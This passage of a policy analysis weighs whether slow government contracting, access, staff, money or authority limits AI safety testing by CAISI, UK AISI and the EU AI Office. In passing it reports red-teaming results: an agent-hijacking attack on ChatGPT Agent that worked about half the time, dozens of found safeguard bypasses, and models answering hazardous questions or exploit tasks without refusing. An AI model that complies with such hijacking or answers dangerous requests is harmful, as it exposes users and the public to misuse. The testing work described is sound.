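The Future of Life Institute lists CAISI among nine outside testers of GPT-5 and says it tested the model's cyber, biological and chemical capabilities and its safeguards. OpenAI released the model a week before NIST signed its agreements for chemical and biological testing. CAISI therefore did not need those agreements, or anything ordered under them, to test GPT-5.

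It isn't publicly known whose tools CAISI used. OpenAI reported only that CAISI had early access under a "newly signed, updated agreement" that covered tests before and after release. The tools were probably not new, because by September 2025 OpenAI had been working with CAISI for more than a year on evaluations that included chemical and biological capabilities. The tests may have come from CAISI's own staff, from UK AISI, which has a research-sharing agreement with CAISI, or from early work with Scale AI.

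Faster contracting might have produced a better test of GPT-5, though it would not have produced an earlier one. If NIST had signed on 22 April 2025, the day of the solicitation, and had still needed 64 days to place its first order, a supplier could have started on 25 June. It would then have had 43 days before the release, which is enough time for red-teaming. OpenAI's campaign on GPT-5 used 19 people with biology PhDs for ten days, and they reported 46 potential ways around the safeguards in about 380 hours. The supplier would have been less likely to finish writing and checking a new question set in six weeks.

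NIST would have had to remove almost the whole delay to get this benefit. Without the 39 days it added by changing the deadline for quotes, the first order would still have come around 8 September, a month after GPT-5's release. In the wide version of the test, which assumes NIST signed in November 2024, a supplier could have started by about 11 January 2025, nearly seven months before the release. That would very probably have been enough time to deliver something useful, but much of the time saved comes from the months before the solicitation, when a new administration took office.

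CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published almost nine months after SecureBio's order took effect, suggests that biology was still a weak spot in CAISI's testing. Its capability scores cover cyber, software, mathematics, and science and knowledge. The only test devoted to biology uses a private set of sensitive questions that CAISI wrote. It measures how often and in how much detail a model answers, not whether the answers are right, so a model that confidently gave wrong instructions would look dangerous. CAISI may also have measured biological skill and withheld the results for security reasons.

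Nobody has published how many days CAISI had with GPT-5, so the effect of longer access can't be judged. More staff would probably have helped. In *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, Melissa Hopkins urged agencies to recruit AI experts who also know biology, or biologists who also know AI, rather than generalists. A biologist on staff could have written questions without a contract. Hopkins also advised CAISI to concentrate on pandemic-scale risks, because dozens of expensive biology tests would be hard to sustain. Following this advice would leave CAISI with less to buy.

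### The EU AI Office's contractors

The EU AI Office depends more heavily on suppliers. On 2 February, FAR.AI announced that it would lead the tender's lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, 2026). Its partners are SecureBio and SaferAI, and there are three subcontractors. The office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models six months later, on 2 August.

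Six months is a sixth of the consortium's three-year programme. FAR.AI plans workshops with the office to produce risk models, scenarios and thresholds, which will inform the evaluations. If the work follows that order, new tests would come fairly late. But the consortium also plans to draw on existing evaluations, which could have been ready much sooner. FAR.AI gave no delivery dates, so it's unclear from the announcement whether the office had usable evaluations on 2 August.

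This case is the best evidence that slow contracting did harm. If the Commission had signed on 17 July 2025, when the call was already open, the consortium would have had 381 days before the powers took effect instead of about 181. It could have written many more tests in the extra 200 days.

Faster contracts wouldn't have let the EU AI Office order an evaluation any sooner, because it couldn't use its powers to compel one before 2 August 2026. After that date, a late delivery could hold up testing if the office needed something that only the consortium could provide. The office has other options, including its own staff and the scientific panel's experts, whom it can appoint without a tender. Developers that signed the EU's Code of Practice must also bring in independent outside evaluators for their models, with some exceptions, so the office may already have some results to work from.

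More access wouldn't have made the consortium's tools ready sooner. More money probably wouldn't have helped either, because the Commission had already set aside up to €9.08 million. A larger technical staff might have helped by starting on the risk models before the contractors arrived.

### Open-weight models

When a company publishes a model's weights, the government can test the model on release day without asking permission, but it needs somewhere to run it. NIST said in its February 2026 notice, quoted by Weslan Hansen of MeriTalk, that CAISI "requires" a hosting service.

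CAISI ran GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, without any publicly known hosting award. It downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and used its own cloud-based servers. CAISI's staff checked the setup themselves by reproducing the scores that Z.ai had reported on two benchmarks. NIST had wanted a supplier that could do this kind of checking.

The report is dated 8 July, 22 days after the release, but it gives a market value for Z.ai as of 17 July, so CAISI must have finished it at least 31 days after the release. A hosting contract could have saved only part of that month, because staff still had to run the tests, compare models and write the report. It isn't public when the model was running properly, so we can't tell how much time a contract would have saved. The report's date is also a poor guide to when testing ended, since the administration stopped publishing the centre's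 assessments that summer.

The wait still mattered because anyone could download GLM-5.2 from the day it was released. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6. It did not refuse any of ten tasks that involved building working software exploits.

Even here, CAISI presumably needed help from Anthropic and OpenAI. It compared GLM-5.2 with Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and ran those three models without the system-level safeguards that their public versions have, so that refusals wouldn't lower the scores.

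The table gives the result for each limit.

| Case | Contracting | Access | Staff | Money | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, Claude models | No change | Better | Perhaps better | Little change | Better, if it guaranteed a longer window |
| CAISI, GPT-5 | Not earlier, perhaps better | Unknown | Probably better | Perhaps better | Unknown |
| EU AI Office | Perhaps better, and perhaps earlier after 2 August 2026 | No change to the contractors' tools | Perhaps better | Little change | Earlier |
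| CAISI, open-weight models | Earlier by some part of a month at most | Little change | Perhaps earlier | Perhaps earlier | Perhaps earlier publication |

Money is the hardest limit to test separately, because it makes a difference only once a testing body has spent it on staff, machines or contracts. If CAISI's $10 million had grown, its column would look better only after it had hired or bought something.

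### Why contracting might still be the limit

Governments may lack the specialist knowledge that some tests need. Max Fenkell told FedScoop that for DualChem, the government knew the risks and Scale AI knew how to build a good test. The results support the idea that a specialised test adds something. Models were right about half the time and the best about 67% of the time, so the questions still separate strong models from weak ones. Models also often recognised that a question had a dangerous use and answered it anyway. Fenkell said Scale "could easily go build this over and over again" in other fields. He is selling the service, but if he is right, how soon the government gets such tests depends on how fast it can commission them.

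One reply is that governments know more than this argument assumes. In July 2025 CAISI's own team found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The team at first thought attackers couldn't exploit the flaws, but it then combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent's instructions, and the full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory was already working with OpenAI on a biology evaluation in 2024. DualChem also fits the argument poorly, because the benchmark took about 20 months even though there was no contract to wait for.

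Specialists can also test new models without a government contract. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tests on a version with OpenAI's biological filters turned off. The model beat every earlier one on three of SecureBio's four knowledge benchmarks. FAR.AI spent 80 hours over one week attacking GPT-5's safeguards. Experts can therefore examine a model even when government purchasing is slow, but the government doesn't choose what they test. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI has the final say over which findings go into its system cards, so officials who read only the card see only the findings the company agreed to include.

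A better argument that contracting holds testing up is that testers who have three days can use only what was ready beforehand. A purchase that ran late six months earlier makes today's test less thorough, and nobody looking only at those three days would think to blame it. Mingyan Liu of the Federation of American Scientists comes closest to this view. Her proposal to use research centres that are already under contract implies that outside checks would take more time and money without the contracts. But she also counts on the centres' secure facilities and technical staff, and doesn't say how much of the saving comes from each.

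CAISI has partly addressed this by building its own tools. Its GLM-5.2 report uses a private software test, a private test of agent hijacking and a set of 285 hacking challenges, all listed as its own work, along with a public test of exploit writing from Carnegie Mellon University. It credits none of them to Analygence, whose order for cyber tasks, listed by HigherGov, had been running for more than ten months. CAISI may be holding the purchased tasks back so that models can't learn them, but its published results don't visibly depend on a supplier. Its own tools were less extensive in biology, where a late contract would hurt most.

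The last argument is that a purchase can fall through, leaving the testing body with nothing. NIST's chemical and biological purchase might have done so if the cost-cutting approvals hadn't come.

That risk is real, but faster contracting wouldn't remove it. Even if NIST had evaluated the quotes in a day, it would still have needed the approvals. The testing body waits for its questions either way, but the delay is a problem of authority, because the remedy is to change who must approve, not to hire more contracting officers.

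### Why it might not be

In-house staff tested GPT-5, both Claude models and GLM-5.2, and none of these tests is known to have waited for a contract. The GPT-5.5 system card again lists both government institutes among OpenAI's outside cyber testers. This is good evidence that contracting doesn't stop testing altogether, but much weaker evidence that the tests were good enough, because staff run the tests they know how to run, and a count of completed tests leaves out whatever they couldn't do.

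Governments also get a lot through voluntary agreements. Neither institute is known to have paid for access to GPT-5, and OpenAI argues that ongoing collaborations "can go deeper and yield more value than one-off pre-deployment evaluations". UK AISI's three months of work support that claim. But under these agreements governments receive a model to test and must still find the people and tools to test it.

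The hardest argument to answer is that developers set the testing windows, and no government purchase can lengthen them. Charnock and colleagues do mention one obstacle that resembles contracting, the need for evaluators and companies to negotiate terms, and suggest that common standards would shorten those talks.

Even a long testing window may open too late for dangers that begin with a company's internal use of a model, and no improvement in government procurement would fix that. METR found no such danger after three weeks with GPT-5, but OpenAI reported METR's warning that if it had, the best time to act would already have passed.

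Some pre-release testing windows last several weeks. The Future of Life Institute asked companies for the longest continuous access they had given an outside evaluator before release. Google DeepMind reported three to five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI reported more than five for Grok 4. A government with a standing contract could place an order and get some work done in that time. These are the companies' own figures for the evaluator with the longest access, and government testers may have had less time.

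### What officials and researchers think

None of the people cited here has directly compared contracting with the other limits on testing. Liu discusses contracts, but as a reason to choose particular assessors. Fenkell talks about what Scale could build, and Hopkins discusses expertise and cost. Michael Kratsios has pointed to the shortage of experts, and Representative Jay Obernolte has pointed to money. Charnock and colleagues focus on access.

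Others stress institutions. The Federal News Network commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) calls for rebuilding the government's expertise. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes CAISI's staff reporting informally to a White House office. It quotes Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, who wants nonpartisan experts to make policy. Others told the reporter that being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

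CAISI's hosting notice is the closest thing to an official statement that a purchase was necessary. But agencies usually have to justify what they buy, so the notice's "requires" may overstate the need. CAISI also went on to evaluate two open-weight models while no award was publicly known.

### How the limits affect one another

Longer windows would make contracting more important. Outside specialists can finish before release only if

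order time + working time ≤ access window

For a ten-day red-teaming campaign, the length of OpenAI's own on GPT-5, the government needs a ten-day window if it has an open order with hours available. If it has to place an order first, it needs 28 days when the order takes 18 days, and 74 days when the order takes 64, as SecureBio's did.

None of these works in a seven-day window. A government that cut its order time from 64 days to 18 would still gain nothing before the release. With a 30-day window, the same cut would determine whether the specialists finish in time. Contracting can therefore seem harmless now but become the delay that holds testing up once developers give testers more time.

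Executive Order 14409, with its window of up to 30 days, could bring this about for cyber tests, but it isn't clear when. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported in August that the White House hadn't disclosed the testing metrics or when companies would start using the framework.

A campaign like OpenAI's would also be cheap enough for simplified purchasing. At an assumed $300 an hour, 380 hours would cost $114,000, well under the $350,000 limit. The Marine Corps plans on 30 days for purchases of that size, which would bring the total to 40 days.

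Staff shortages also slow contracts down. The biologist who knows what a good test question looks like has to describe the work, answer bidders' questions and judge the quotes, which takes time away from testing models. NIST rewrote its chemical and biological request after the first deadline had passed, which may have been a sign of this strain.

Bidders are adding to agencies' work. In FedScoop's *AI slop responses to RFPs, RFIs are overwhelming federal agencies*, Anil Chaudhry, an adviser at the Department of Transportation, said his department used to get about ten responses to a notice and now gets 500, because firms write them with chatbots. If each response takes half an hour to read, reading time grows from five hours to 250, or about six weeks for one person. NIST may not get nearly as many for specialised biology work. The Defense Department has told bidders that it may use AI to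 help review their proposals, while leaving the decision to people. Construction lawyer Michael Brewer warned that such tools could misdescribe details that decide an award.

Contracts can also make up for missing staff. HigherGov estimates that the Analygence order supports about 13 full-time workers. As long as CAISSI has no vacancies, an order like that may be its quickest way to add people, so slow contracting does more harm during a hiring freeze.

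Signing contracts faster doesn't increase the number of specialists, however. SecureBio has an agreement with NIST, belongs to the EU consortium and tests OpenAI's models before release. FAR.AI leads that consortium and has also tested for OpenAI. If all their clients want biologists in the week a new model is released, some will have to wait even with a signed contract.

### Tests that never happened

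All four cases involve a government body that was testing or preparing to test. A test that nobody could run leaves no report, and usually no sign that anyone wanted it, so these cases may understate the harm done by contracting. Suppose CAISI wanted to check whether GPT-5 could sabotage AI research but had never bought a suitable test. The only public trace would be the market research notice of March 2025, with nothing in GPT-5's system card.

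Developers' documents have the same gap. The Future of Life Institute lists the nine organisations that tested GPT-5, but there is no list of those that asked for access and didn't get it, or that had access but lacked the staff to use it. Unusually, Anthropic reported that Apollo Research decided not to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

The missing records can also make contracting look like a bigger cause of delay than it is. Governments have to publish many of their solicitations and awards, so anyone can count the days between them. Talks with a developer about access are private, and a refusal may never become known. There is also no public record of biologists who turn down government salaries. A search limited to delays with public dates would find mostly contracting delays, even if access problems had held up far more tests.
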